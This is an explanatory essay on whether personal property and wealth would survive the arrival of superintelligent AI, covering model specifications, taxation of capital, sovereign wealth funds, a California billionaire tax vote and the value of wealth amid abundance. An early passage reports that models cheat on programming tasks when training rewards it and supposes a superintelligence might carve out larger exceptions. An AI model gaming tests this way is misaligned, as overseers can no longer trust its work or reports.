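Alexander defends the survival of property as one of many possible outcomes. He agrees that nobody would get anything if AI were misaligned. But if people do align it, he thinks they may use the present approach, in which a developer writes a model specification and trains its AI to follow it. The AI would serve its users, obey national law and defer to a corporate board, which would probably come to include the government. These are roughly the instructions for a good remote worker, and Alexander doubts that developers would have time to replace them before superintelligence arrived.

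Leaders could then ask superintelligent advisers how to get through the transition safely, and today's institutions would gradually turn into later ones. Rich people would want to preserve the system that made them rich, and anyone trying to overthrow it would face the usual difficulties of starting a revolution. Property could survive this way even if AIs didn't believe in it, as long as they followed instructions from institutions that uphold it.

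Lermen replied that OpenAI wrote its specification for chatbots and included little about what a superintelligence should do if it could take over. He also thought that a model trained on a document may not understand it, and may not want to follow it even if it does. The specification instructed models not to act as enforcers of the law, which Lermen thought undermined the idea that they would uphold property rights. This last objection is weaker than the others, because an AI could obey the law and leave enforcement to courts and police, as most people do.

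In the same discussion, in early 2026, one commenter pointed out that models still cheated on programming tasks, and took this as evidence that they hadn't really absorbed their specifications. Another replied that models generally follow their specifications, but learn to make an exception for programming when training accidentally rewards cheating. Experiments had shown that learning to cheat can lead to worse behaviour elsewhere, but also that changing the instructions given during training can greatly reduce the cheating. So a specification has some influence on a model's behaviour, but training rewards can override it. A superintelligence trained in the same imperfect way might make an exception for something far more important than programming. Alexander granted that no existing method works reliably in every situation, and said only that if humans survive, they will have found one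 that does.

If AI did obey the law, the surgeon would keep her shares, and the courts would protect her from a manager who tried to steal them. Her property would still depend on the law, which governments can change. She could also lose it in legal trades with someone who had a better AI.

### AI guided by its own moral judgement

In his earlier essay, Alexander considers superintelligences so well aligned that they rule like benevolent gods. They might end wealth inequality immediately, or they might let rich people enjoy their position for a generation or two, so that the rich didn't feel robbed, while moving everyone towards a world where wealth hardly mattered.

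Alexander doesn't expect developers to build AI like this, because companies and governments would each rather have an AI that follows them. Even an unselfish developer might want to keep an off switch in case the AI's moral judgement turned out terrible. He thinks this outcome mostly depends on there being an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent mind would find convincing, whatever its makers had intended.

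But developers might build such an AI without planning to. Another commenter suggested that making an AI reliably follow its owners' intentions could be harder than giving it moral rules, and that most moral systems would forbid one person from owning galaxies while others had almost nothing. The surgeon would have less to fear from those rules than a billionaire would. She might lose the extra wealth from her shares and still live longer and more comfortably than any shareholder does today.

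## Whether governments or rulers would tax, share or seize wealth

If AI systems reliably obeyed people, those giving the orders would decide whether the surgeon kept her shares. A parliament might tax the shares and send some of the money to her neighbour, who has no savings, while a dictator might take everything from both of them. How worried she should be depends partly on why governments have looked after people like her so far.

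### Why states have needed their people

Laine argues that modern governments have treated their people well because they needed them. A feudal lord did best by taking what he could from illiterate peasants and spending it on wars with his neighbours. Since the Industrial Revolution, countries have competed better if they had educated workers, customers with money, and scientists free enough to have new ideas. Governments also need taxpayers and soldiers. Laine argues that this incentive would disappear once machines could do all the work. He expects people to become irrelevant to the state rather than exploited by it.

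In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain democracy as a concession by the rich. When poor people are organised enough to threaten a revolution, the rich can offer them money, but everyone knows that the payments might stop once the threat has passed. Giving poor people the vote makes the promise believable, because they can then set taxes themselves. Industry strengthened the threat by bringing together large numbers of workers who could strike or revolt. Trammell and Patel cite Ben Garfinkel for the worrying possibility that AI will take away workers' economic power and, as a result, their political power.

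Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rich have the most reason to overthrow a democracy when inequality is high, because voters then want to tax them heavily. Full automation could both raise inequality and make crowds less dangerous. But a coup is risky, and the rich might gain little from one. Mowshowitz points out that in a very wealthy automated economy, a very small tax could let everyone live in comfort. If output had grown a hundredfold, 1 percent of it would equal everything the economy produces today.

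*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), which Laine wrote with Luke Drago, compares governments that live off AI to governments that live off oil. An oil state can fund itself without educating its people or asking for their consent. Norway is the usual exception, and it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, so a country's institutions when the money arrives may matter a lot. The comparison is too optimistic in one way, because even an oil state needs human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, while a government with advanced AI might not need them. The coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed partly because special forces refused to storm the parliament building.

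### Whether the power to destroy could keep power dispersed

Trammell and Patel think democracy could outlast useful human work. People get power from being needed for production, but also from being able to cause great damage, and AI might spread that ability widely, for example by helping people engineer viruses. They imagine a disgruntled worker who threatens to release a virus unless he gets $100,000 a year. They regard the law against this as a political fact rather than a technological one. They hope people could keep enough power to demand a say in how laws are written, but not enough to devastate the world. They compare this to exercise, which people took up at the gym when physical work no longer kept them fit.

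Jan Kulveit, who studies how people could gradually lose control to AI, found this unconvincing. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, he lists several things besides the economy that keep a state under human control: humans do its thinking and staff its security forces, and citizens vote and might revolt. He expects AI to weaken all of these at roughly the same time as it replaces labour.

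He also has two objections to the virus example. Engineered viruses kill people, so they would threaten a state less as it came to run on machines. And if the threat did work, a large free population would be a serious danger to the state, which would want to watch people more closely or have fewer of them. Predictive policing could find dissenters before they organised.

Kulveit's argument is stronger. Trammell and Patel don't describe an arrangement that would give ordinary people just the right amount of destructive power, and a government would have good reason to take that power away. His objections are weaker against a power to switch off machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) mentions a mechanism that would disable important AI hardware if enough of its keyholders agreed. This wouldn't directly endanger anyone's life,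 and it would work against a state that ran on data centres. But the keyholders Bostrom has in mind are governments, so the mechanism would protect the surgeon only if one of them was still accountable to her.

Even secure elections might not be enough to make governments share wealth. Kulveit criticizes economists for treating people's wishes as fixed when culture shapes them. If a few owners controlled the AI systems that everyone talked to, voters could keep all their rights but gradually come to want what the owners wanted.

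### How shareholders could lose out too

A ruler who relies on private investors to build factories also has a reason to leave their property alone. If his own AI systems could design, build and run the factories, he wouldn't need their money.

Large owners can be vulnerable even without such machines. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when police arrested him in 2003. About a year later the state forced the sale of the main production unit of his oil company, Yukos, and the unit ended up with state-owned Rosneft. Ordinary Yukos shareholders lost nearly all of their investment along with him.

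Democratic governments have milder methods. The United States can order companies to give its contracts priority, and in extreme cases it can control their prices. It could also impose a special tax or make foreign shareholders sell their shares. Bostrom notes that defence contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading their factories across important political districts. But an AI company would have few employees for its size, and voters might blame it for the loss of millions of jobs, so fewer politicians would have a reason to defend its owners.

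A company's founders can shut out other shareholders without breaking any law. In one version of the company Bostrom imagines, every share earns the same profit, but an ordinary share has one vote and a founder's share might have a thousand. If these were the only two kinds of share, founders who held a thousandth of the shares would have just over half the votes. The surgeon would get her dividends as long as the founders chose to pay them, but she would have no say over what the company told the AI to do.

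Nationalising the company wouldn't necessarily put voters in charge either. Harry Truman didn't learn that his government was building an atomic bomb until he became president, even though he had been vice president.

If a small group did keep control of superintelligent AI, Mowshowitz would expect it to share some of the wealth but hold on to power, with inequality close to its maximum. The surgeon might then receive the same allowance as her neighbour, despite her shares.

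### Why taxing capital would be easier to justify but cost more

Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier to justify if voters stay in charge. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage them to work hard and start companies, but that incentive wouldn't matter once machines did both. People also tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages, so a government might tax it heavily without making anyone fear for their other rights.

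Taxing capital would slow growth more after the transition to advanced AI than it does now. Rich countries now grow mainly because technology makes workers more productive. If a tax leads people to save less, the economy ends up smaller than it would have been, but it eventually grows about as fast as before. When machines build more machines, the growth rate itself depends on how much output people reinvest.

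Suppose capital earns 30 percent a year and its owners reinvest 80 percent of that, so the economy grows by 24 percent a year. If the government takes a quarter of all capital income and gives it to people who spend all of it, growth falls to 18 percent. After 30 years, the economy is 143 times its original size instead of 635 times. That is a large loss, but by then the yearly payments alone are about 36 times the whole economy's original income.

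The loss would be smaller if the recipients invested some of the money. But Trammell and Patel think taking from the rich would still slow growth if the rich could earn higher returns than everyone else. Mowshowitz argues that even if robots worked just as hard whatever the tax rate, whoever directs them would choose different projects if the government took most of the gains.

### How quickly capital could move

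Capital already pays lower tax rates than wages in most countries, probably because its owners can easily invest elsewhere. Trammell and Patel expect this to get worse. In their example, an investor has the same amount of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its taxes. She leaves her existing machines where they are and puts all her new investment in the other country. If she starts with one unit of capital in each country, and we ignore the tax itself and any wear on the machines, then after $t$ years at a return of $r$ the low-tax country has

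$$2(1+r)^t - 1$$

units, while the high-tax country still has one. At a return of 5 percent, it takes a little over eight years before she has twice as much in the low-tax country. At 100 percent, it takes about seven months. (Trammell and Patel give rounder figures of about a decade and one year.)

This happens faster when machines wear out or become obsolete. If AI chips lose 30 percent of their value every year and nobody replaces them, about half their value is gone after two years.

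Today, an owner who moves a factory has to find people who can run it. With full automation, she could build almost anywhere, including places where nobody lives. Some capital might end up beyond the reach of any government, in international waters or eventually in space.

Countries could agree to tax capital at the same rate, but they would need a way to punish those that refused. In 2010 the United States passed a law threatening foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America if they didn't report their American customers. The threat got Switzerland to abandon its banking secrecy because the American economy is so much larger than the Swiss one. Today a tax haven's small population limits its economy. If machines did all the work, a haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow the rest of the world combined, and then nobody could threaten it. Trammell and Patel's main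 hope is that AI will make it easier for countries to monitor each other and keep their promises, but they call this hope tenuous.

Mowshowitz is less worried about capital flight on Earth, because governments can restrict the movement of capital and strong countries can impose their rules on weak ones. But he doubts that voters who had lost both their economic and military power would still control the strong countries.

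### Taxes on spending, inheritance and land

The economist Tom Holden objected to the tax Trammell and Patel propose and would tax consumption instead. In Mowshowitz's summary, Holden argues that unequal wealth matters only because it lets some people consume far more than others, and that taking capital hurts investment when production needs only capital.

Suppose a consumption tax adds 50 percent to every price. Someone with $100 can buy $67 worth of goods today, or invest the money at a 30 percent return and buy $87 worth a year from now. She still gets 30 percent more for waiting. A 50 percent tax on her capital income would reduce that to 15 percent, and she might spend the money now instead.

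Trammell and Patel later added a note accepting part of this. They agree that in a simple economy where capital does everything, a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving. But a billionaire who reinvests everything pays no consumption tax, and such people could end up owning nearly all the machines. The rich might also put off spending until a friendlier government lowered the rate.

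Trammell and Patel want to spread ownership of capital mainly because it is a source of power. If only consumption mattered, they argue, the state might as well own all the capital and share out what it produces. AI entrepreneurs could still compete, so this wouldn't require central planning. Mowshowitz agrees that great wealth turns into power. He also doubts that anyone could clearly separate consumption from investment. A billionaire who buys a newspaper to influence elections, for instance, could call it an investment.

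Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidize small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby. People seem to care less about their heirs' spending than about their own future spending, and roughly half of what they leave is money they would have used if they had lived longer. An inheritance tax should therefore reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital would. But it would raise very little if the very rich stopped dying, as Mowshowitz expects.

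Trammell and Patel also suggest making individuals spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must. If everyone had to spend a fifth, a fortune earning 30 percent could grow by at most 10 percent, and patient savers couldn't pull as far ahead. The state would confiscate any of the required amount left unspent, which amounts to a 100 percent tax on saving above a certain level. Mowshowitz thinks this would cause huge waste, because owners would have to use up resources they had no use for. They might also try to pass off investments such as research as spending. Trammell and Patel suggest that a maximum spending rate might be necessary for people with little capital, so that they didn't use up the only thing they and their descendants had to live on.

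Taxing land avoids many of these problems, because owners can't move land abroad and the tax doesn't reduce the amount of it. But if a field rents for $1,000 a year, nobody will want to own it once the tax is higher than that. A tax on natural resources therefore can't raise more than the resources earn, which is about 5 percent of world income. Even a tax that took all of that 5 percent would leave the other 95 percent as unequal as before.

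In a vastly richer economy, a resource share of 5 percent of income would still be more than enough to end poverty. Mowshowitz supports taxing resources as an efficient way to raise revenue. Urban land earns more than the 5 percent figure suggests, but mainly because people want to be near each other. The resource share could eventually rise substantially if solar panels and robot factories filled most of the available land.

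Most of these taxes would narrow the gaps in wealth between people without necessarily changing their ranking. A billionaire who pays half of his income in tax is still far richer than a surgeon. Over several generations, though, a permanent limit on inequality could change which groups own most of the wealth. Trammell and Patel expect it to favour those with the most children, since having more siblings would no longer leave a child much poorer.

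### Promises made before the profits arrive

A company can also promise to share its profits before anyone knows how large they will be. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment and entitled its nonprofit to everything above the cap. In October 2025, it replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Sam Altman had argued earlier that year that the cap made sense when one AI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies.

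Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, all of it with a hundredfold cap. They could then have received up to $1 trillion.

| Total value to divide | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

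This leaves out the foundation's right to extra shares and the lower caps that OpenAI planned for later investors. Still, it shows that the nonprofit does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is merely very successful, and much worse if OpenAI comes to dominate the world economy. The cap would have done most to prevent a permanent shareholder elite in that extreme case.

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes a similar promise for AI companies in general. A company would sign a binding agreement to give away part of its profits if they ever became a substantial fraction of world output. For example, it might owe a fifth of any profits above 1 percent of world output. If its profits reached 3 percent of world output, it would give away 0.4 percent of world output and keep 2.6 percent. Companies might agree because the promise would cost them almost nothing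 unless they became extremely rich, and signing could earn them goodwill.

The clause would start to cost the company large sums only when it was powerful enough to get out of it. OpenAI changed its structure, with the agreement of the state officials who oversaw its nonprofit, well before any investor had reached the hundredfold limit on a large scale. An enforceable promise is better than a voluntary one, but it would work only if the courts remained stronger than the company.

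In Bostrom's open global investment model, one or more AI companies would sell shares as widely as possible to people, funds and governments around the world, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose confiscatory taxes on them. Some of the data centres would be in other countries, which could seize them if the host broke its promise. Powerful people everywhere would own shares, so they would have a personal reason to defend property rights.

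Bostrom argues that letting investors worldwide own shares in AI companies would be more equal than nationalisation by the United States. He estimates that the Gini coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92. If every American had an equal stake in a national AI project, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96, because 95.8 percent of humanity would have no stake.

This comparison is probably somewhat generous to Bostrom's model, because founders and early investors own much more of a typical AI company than of the stock market as a whole. Where someone lives also matters a great deal. The surgeon's American neighbour would have a stake in a national project, but under Bostrom's model he couldn't afford one and would need a charity or government to buy it for him. A poor person in another country would be in the same position under Bostrom's model and would get nothing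 from an American national project.

Bostrom expects governments to levy ordinary taxes on AI profits and spend some of the money on people without shares. But a binding promise never to impose confiscatory taxes could rule out the steep taxes on capital that Trammell and Patel think are needed. Bostrom offers his model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, so a government might want its promises to expire. Investors would then have less reason to trust those promises.

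### Public wealth funds and dividends

A public fund could give people a stake in AI without requiring them to buy one. OpenAI suggested such a fund in a policy paper on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* reports that the fund would cover every citizen, including those with no investments. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's paper also proposed higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes these ideas as early and exploratory.

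By June, the idea of giving Americans shares in AI companies had supporters in both major parties. President Donald Trump told reporters that the public should have a "partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). But no legal mechanism existed for distributing such shares (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*).

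Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 18 June to create an AI sovereign wealth fund. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, which they would pay in shares. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion, or roughly $20,600 for each American. Paying out 5 percent a year would give each American just over $1,000 annually.

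If the tax didn't affect share prices, an American with about $41,000 in these companies would break even, losing half of it but gaining a stake in the fund worth the same amount. Someone with more would lose overall, and the surgeon's neighbour would gain. Large AI shareholders would keep the same ranking among themselves but fall behind people whose wealth was in banks, oil or land.

The bill would also concentrate a lot of power in a seven-member commission. The president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and after Senate confirmation they would vote the fund's shares in every large AI company. This might keep company leaders from ignoring everyone else, but it would also give a president a strong reason to fill the commission with allies.

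OpenAI has reportedly discussed something much smaller, a 5 percent stake for the US government (Abdullahi 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). At the $850 billion valuation that Stan gives, the stake would have been worth about $125 per American, and paying out 5 percent of it each year would have given each person about $6 annually. OpenAI would have to become more than a hundred times as valuable for the payments to match those in Sanders's plan.

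The government might not pay anything directly to citizens. An analysis in Fortune (2026) found no rule requiring it to use income from its shareholdings to help people harmed by AI. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may be offering a stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit. A government that owns part of a company has a reason to protect its value, and voters whose dividends depend on the company might also want to protect it.

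*Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026) reports that nearly seven in ten Americans support a compulsory transfer from AI firms. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). But most people outside the countries that host the leading AI companies would get nothing from a national fund unless their own governments bought shares in those companies.

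### California's vote on a billionaire tax

In November 2026, California voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5 percent tax on billionaires' wealth that would have mostly funded healthcare. The count reported in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026) was 52.8 to 47.2 percent. The union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion. Opponents spent $378 million to defeat it, which was less than 0.4 percent of that amount and more than ten times what supporters spent.

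Besides money, opponents of the tax had the support of Governor Gavin Newsom and other prominent Democrats. They also warned that billionaires would leave California, which depends heavily on income tax from the rich. A national tax would be harder to escape by moving, because the United States taxes its citizens even when they live abroad.

Voters were more willing to tax high incomes. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that Californians extended a tax increase on individual incomes above $371,000. Washington voters kept a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters adopted a graduated tax with a rate of 8.4 percent on income above the same threshold.

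If nearly all income came from capital, income taxes would do much of what a wealth tax is meant to do. But American income tax generally applies to gains on shares only when the owner sells them. A founder whose stake doubled every year might owe almost nothing without selling, while a surgeon who received dividends would pay tax on them.

The vote is some evidence that democracies won't automatically redistribute AI fortunes, even while elections work and people still have economic power. It is weaker evidence of what voters would want after losing their wages. Most Californians still live mainly on earnings, and people who don't need redistribution to live are freer to worry about driving billionaires away.

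Voters may also find it harder to change their minds later, because on the same day they narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. Legislators can't override the ban. The union plans to try again in 2028, but voters would have to undo Proposition 42 as well.

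## What wealth and status would still buy in a time of abundance

Suppose AI obeys the law and no government takes the surgeon's shares. She could become a thousand times richer and still notice little difference, because her neighbour, who owns nothing, also has machines that cook for him, treat his illnesses and build him any house he likes.

### The case that wealth would stop mattering

Elon Musk has repeatedly predicted something like this. At an investment forum in Washington in November 2025, he said that if AI and robotics kept improving, money would "stop being relevant at some point in the future" (Fox Business, *Musk predicts 'money will stop being relevant in the future'*). According to an informal transcript by Shimabukuro (2025), he also recommended Iain Banks's Culture novels, about a civilisation without money, and added that electricity and mass would still be constraints.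 According to Kanchwala's *'Money Won't Matter In 2036'*, he has also named 2036 as the year. In September 2026 he told a Chinese state broadcaster that robots would build a castle for anyone who wanted one. Fore's *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future* (2026) notes that Musk keeps pushing his timeline back and that his fortune had grown by about $300 billion that year.

The remark about electricity and mass is a large concession. If energy and matter stay limited, people will still need a way to decide who gets them, and without prices that means queues, rationing or a ruler's preference. Musk's prediction is more plausible for ordinary goods, which might become so cheap that nobody bothers to charge for them.

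Mowshowitz has a better version, which doesn't require money to disappear. He imagines one man with a million dollars and a nice apartment and another who owns the Andromeda galaxy, and asks what the second man would do with it. Mowshowitz would happily let other people own galaxies if he had a thousand times what he has now and neither he nor his loved ones aged or died. Ben Thompson similarly asks, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, whether it matters who owns the robots if every material desire is already met. Both can accept Trammell and Patel's forecast of extreme inequality and still deny that it would hurt anyone.

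Mowshowitz also cites a review of earlier studies, published in *Nature*, which concluded that economic inequality doesn't mean poor well-being or mental health. But those studies covered societies far less unequal than one in which some people own planets. One of his readers replied that happiness is the wrong thing to measure, because the real danger is that people with no stake in a society stop upholding its property rights.

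### What robots couldn't make more of

In *The Singularity Will Not Eliminate Money* (2012), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard answered the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who expected abundance to make money obsolete. Hibbard thought at least three things would keep their economic value: "intelligent matter" (brains or anything else that can think), influence over public policy, and land on Earth. He added usable energy, certain chemical elements, and historical objects such as paintings by Vermeer.

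The list still holds, but the things on it are scarce in different ways. The supply of energy and computation is finite but can grow enormously, so a bigger fortune would buy more of both. Only about three dozen paintings by Vermeer survive, and economic growth won't increase that number.

Suppose 100,000 people all want one of the 1,000 plots on the world's best beach equally badly. The richest thousand will get them. If everybody's wealth grows a thousandfold, the same thousand people will get the plots at a thousand times the price, and a surgeon who ranks 2,000th in wealth still won't get one. Only her rank matters for positional goods like this, so her growing fortune helps her only if it grows faster than other people's.

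The economist Fred Hirsch argued in the 1970s that people want more positional goods as they get richer. As The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* summarises him, people then spend more time competing, and these goods take a growing share of the economy. Nick Bostrom regards some of this competition as a failure of coordination, since everyone would have more time for better things if they all agreed to stop. Such an agreement would be hard to keep, because anyone who broke it could get the goods that the others had stopped competing for.

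In experiments by Imas and a colleague, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that some others, chosen at random, wouldn't be able to get it. The product was the same, and the buyers weren't showing off, because they were anonymous. This is decent evidence that a taste for exclusive things would outlast ordinary shortages, though we can't infer from it how much of a vast fortune people would spend on them.

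Political influence is positional too. A country can have only one law on how far people may redesign their own minds, and a donor with a galaxy could outspend the surgeon to influence it, however comfortable she was. Trammell suggested on Patel's podcast that people might get into an arms race over what society looks like and what people believe. Mowshowitz accepts that this is the good argument against his view. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to say that technology billionaires didn't turn their money into political power but now says he can't claim that about all of them. One reader responded to Mowshowitz's cheerful line about galaxies by suggesting that his galactic neighbors would kill him.

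Other people's attention stays scarce because nobody has more than 24 hours in a day. Thompson is convinced that most people will still want human lovers, even though machines might be excellent company, and that courtship and its status games will therefore continue. He doubts that anyone will impress a partner with perfect goods that any robot could make. He also thinks people judge their lives by comparison, and that social media has made this worse by showing everyone how the rich live. So he rather likes the idea of rich people leaving to explore other galaxies, where others would no longer see how they live.

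### How fast extra wealth loses its value

For things that growth can multiply, the answer to Mowshowitz's question depends on how quickly each extra unit becomes less valuable. Let $c$ be a person's resources, measured in comfortable present-day incomes. Three simple possibilities for their value to her are

$$u = c, \qquad u = \ln c, \qquad u = 1 - \frac{1}{c}$$

If value is linear in resources, a thousand times the resources are worth a thousand times as much. If it is logarithmic, every thousandfold increase in resources adds about 6.9 to their value. Under the last formula, value never rises above 1, however much she has.

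Suppose the surgeon has 1,000 comfortable incomes and a magnate has a million. She can take a gamble that would leave her with either as much as the magnate or a single income. The last column gives the lowest chance of winning at which she should be willing to take it.

| How value grows | Surgeon | Magnate | Chance of winning she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Logarithmic | 6.9 | 13.8 | 50% |
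| With a ceiling | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 99.9% |

If the value of wealth is logarithmic, large gaps in wealth will still matter. The surgeon is only halfway to the magnate on a logarithmic scale, and the next thousandfold increase would be worth as much to her as the last one. Each extra dollar matters less to her as she gets richer, but a thousandfold gap matters exactly as much as it does between people today. The gap becomes trivial only if value has a ceiling, or at least flattens out much faster than a logarithm.

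A ceiling is plausible for any fixed set of goods. Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. More horses are better, but even an infinite number might not make its people as well off as a middle-class American is today. Each product that is truly different raises the ceiling, while a loaf of bread twice the usual size doesn't. In one version of his formula, somebody who spreads $c$ evenly over $L$ products gets

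$$u = L\left(1 - \frac{L}{c}\right)$$

With one product, this reduces to the formula with a ceiling of 1. With 500 products, the ceiling is 500, and the surgeon gets 250 while the magnate gets nearly 500. The gap between them hardly mattered with one product but is now large, though neither has gained any resources.

Someone who can't think of a use for a galaxy may be like a horseman who can't think of a use for a million horses. This is a good but incomplete reply to Mowshowitz, because the inventions that have improved life most, such as antibiotics and telephones, became cheap enough for billions of people. Galaxy owners would have an advantage only if someone invented something wonderful that always took a galaxy to make.

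The history of computing gives mixed evidence on whether computation loses value as it becomes abundant. The speakers on Patel's podcast said that the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling. Trammell described what he called the pessimistic version of Moore's law, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months because people are running out of uses for it. But Patel pointed out that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent in June 2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips were available. Smarter AI models had made the same computation more useful.

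In any case, most people's tastes might not determine who owns the galaxies. The most persistent savers would end up with most of the wealth, and Trammell argued that these would be people who never tire of extra resources. One might want to explore the universe, and another might be a utilitarian who wants to fill it with happy beings and could create about twice as many with twice the resources. Imas replied that people mostly accumulate wealth to be admired, and that the great industrialists eventually spent theirs on things like libraries. Trammell answered that people with limitless appetites have always existed, but they died, and their heirs or foundations spent the money.

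### Buying years of life

Money would keep its value for longer if it bought time. Robert Hall and Charles Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, explain why richer countries spend a growing share of their income on health. In simplified form, the value of a life is the number of years $T$ multiplied by the value of each year:

$$V = T \times u(c)$$

As people spend more on things like clothes or a third car, each purchase adds less to $u(c)$, the utility they get from a year's consumption. An extra year of life adds the whole of $u(c)$, which is larger for richer people. An early version of the paper projected that health would take 33 percent of American spending by the middle of the century.

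In 2026 an online critic of permanent inequality in space extended the same idea to the ownership of galaxies. A thousand galaxies contain roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one. If people eventually ran their minds on computers, their energy supply would limit how long they could keep thinking, so the owner of a thousand galaxies would live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one. Mansions might lose their appeal quickly, but lifespan would keep rising in proportion to wealth.

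The argument is reasonable about how many years wealth could buy, but less certain about what those years would be worth. Alexander's *Book Review* of Bostrom's book on utopia, in Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes pleasures that run out over a very long life from those that may not. A reader might exhaust what she can get from Shakespeare after a few decades of study, but still enjoy a cup of tea on her 200th birthday as much as one a century earlier. If the billionth year of life is as good as earlier ones, the value of wealth is close to linear. But many people might care very little about a year so far away, when they may have become very different people.

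For anyone alive today, the price of the first effective treatments for ageing matters sooner. If they cost as little as a vaccine, the surgeon's fortune would not buy her a longer life than her neighbour's. If they were scarce for even a decade, old people who couldn't afford them could die before the abundance arrived, and nothing later could make up for that.

### Buying a better mind or body

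Today people can use their intelligence to make money but can't buy much intelligence with it. After the transition, money might buy a better memory, more energy or a happier temperament, while natural gifts might no longer earn anything.

Enhancement could also make wealth lose its value more slowly. In the future Alexander describes, people could alter themselves to appreciate art as far beyond Shakespeare as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog. Someone with such a mind could use resources that would be wasted on the surgeon as she is now. Hibbard expected intelligent matter to stay scarce however much of it existed, because at least some people would want unlimited amounts.

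More worryingly, people who had improved their minds could be better at gaining influence and use it to get further improvements, until nobody else could catch up. They might then be as hard to restrain as a misaligned AI. The surgeon might not need to improve her own mind if an equally capable AI worked for her, though the distinction between extending her mind and having an AI work for her is blurry. She would still have to understand what the AI was telling her, because she couldn't delegate that.

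Wealth might decide who wins even in games. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about a world where superintelligence has gone well and people's efforts are no longer needed. He thinks sport is one of the things that could still give life a purpose. Alexander doubts it, because if everyone has a robot body, the richest player can buy the best one and win. A league could require identical bodies, but he expects players would then compete mainly by arguing over what counts as an unfair advantage.

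### Which kinds of status would last

The surgeon's professional standing depends on patients needing her skill. People can still admire a skill after machines surpass it. Interest in chess has grown since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because people enjoy watching humans compete. But surgical patients want the operation to succeed, and hardly anyone would choose a worse surgeon to make it more exciting. If machines surpassed her, she would probably lose most of her professional standing unless her patients also valued her company.

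Public office could remain a source of status as long as the law reserved it for humans. Trammell doesn't expect the rules that keep legislators, judges and jurors human to last very long, because he thinks societies that let AI run their politics would work better and tend to outcompete the rest. Laine was more optimistic about human politicians. An office can also keep its prestige after losing its powers, as Europe's remaining monarchies have, so a human judge might keep her title and social standing long after an AI had begun to write the judgments.

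Connections to the people who built AI are useful only if those people can grant favours. If AI divides things by a fixed rule, having a relative at OpenAI won't help. More ordinary connections might matter either way. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* suggests that people would get the remaining human jobs through whom they know, since everyone would have access to the same knowledge.

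Family standing has often survived revolutions. But a family name might matter less if people stopped dying, because the founder of a dynasty would keep her position and her great-grandchildren would never inherit it.

Fame earned during the transition could grow afterwards. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander makes fun of well-off people in Silicon Valley who are terrified of joining a permanent underclass. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth, so Alexander thinks the worst outcome in a future owned by AI oligarchs is a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. He asks whether it's worth spending the last years of the human era on getting a moon 20 percent bigger than everyone else's. He would rather people did something that later generations will remember. He thinks this would be surprisingly easy, because future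 historians would vastly outnumber the people now alive and spaceships could carry a copy of today's entire internet.

Arithmetic supports Alexander's view. If the future held $10^{20}$ people and one in a million of them studied our period, there would be about 12,500 historians for each person alive today. But if historians remembered everybody, being remembered would no longer set anyone apart, and the leading figures of the transition would still get most of the attention. Alexander's main example is also weak. He contrasts St. Veronica, who became famous for giving Jesus a cloth to wipe his face, with the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem, who is forgotten. But Veronica doesn't appear in the Gospels and may never have existed.

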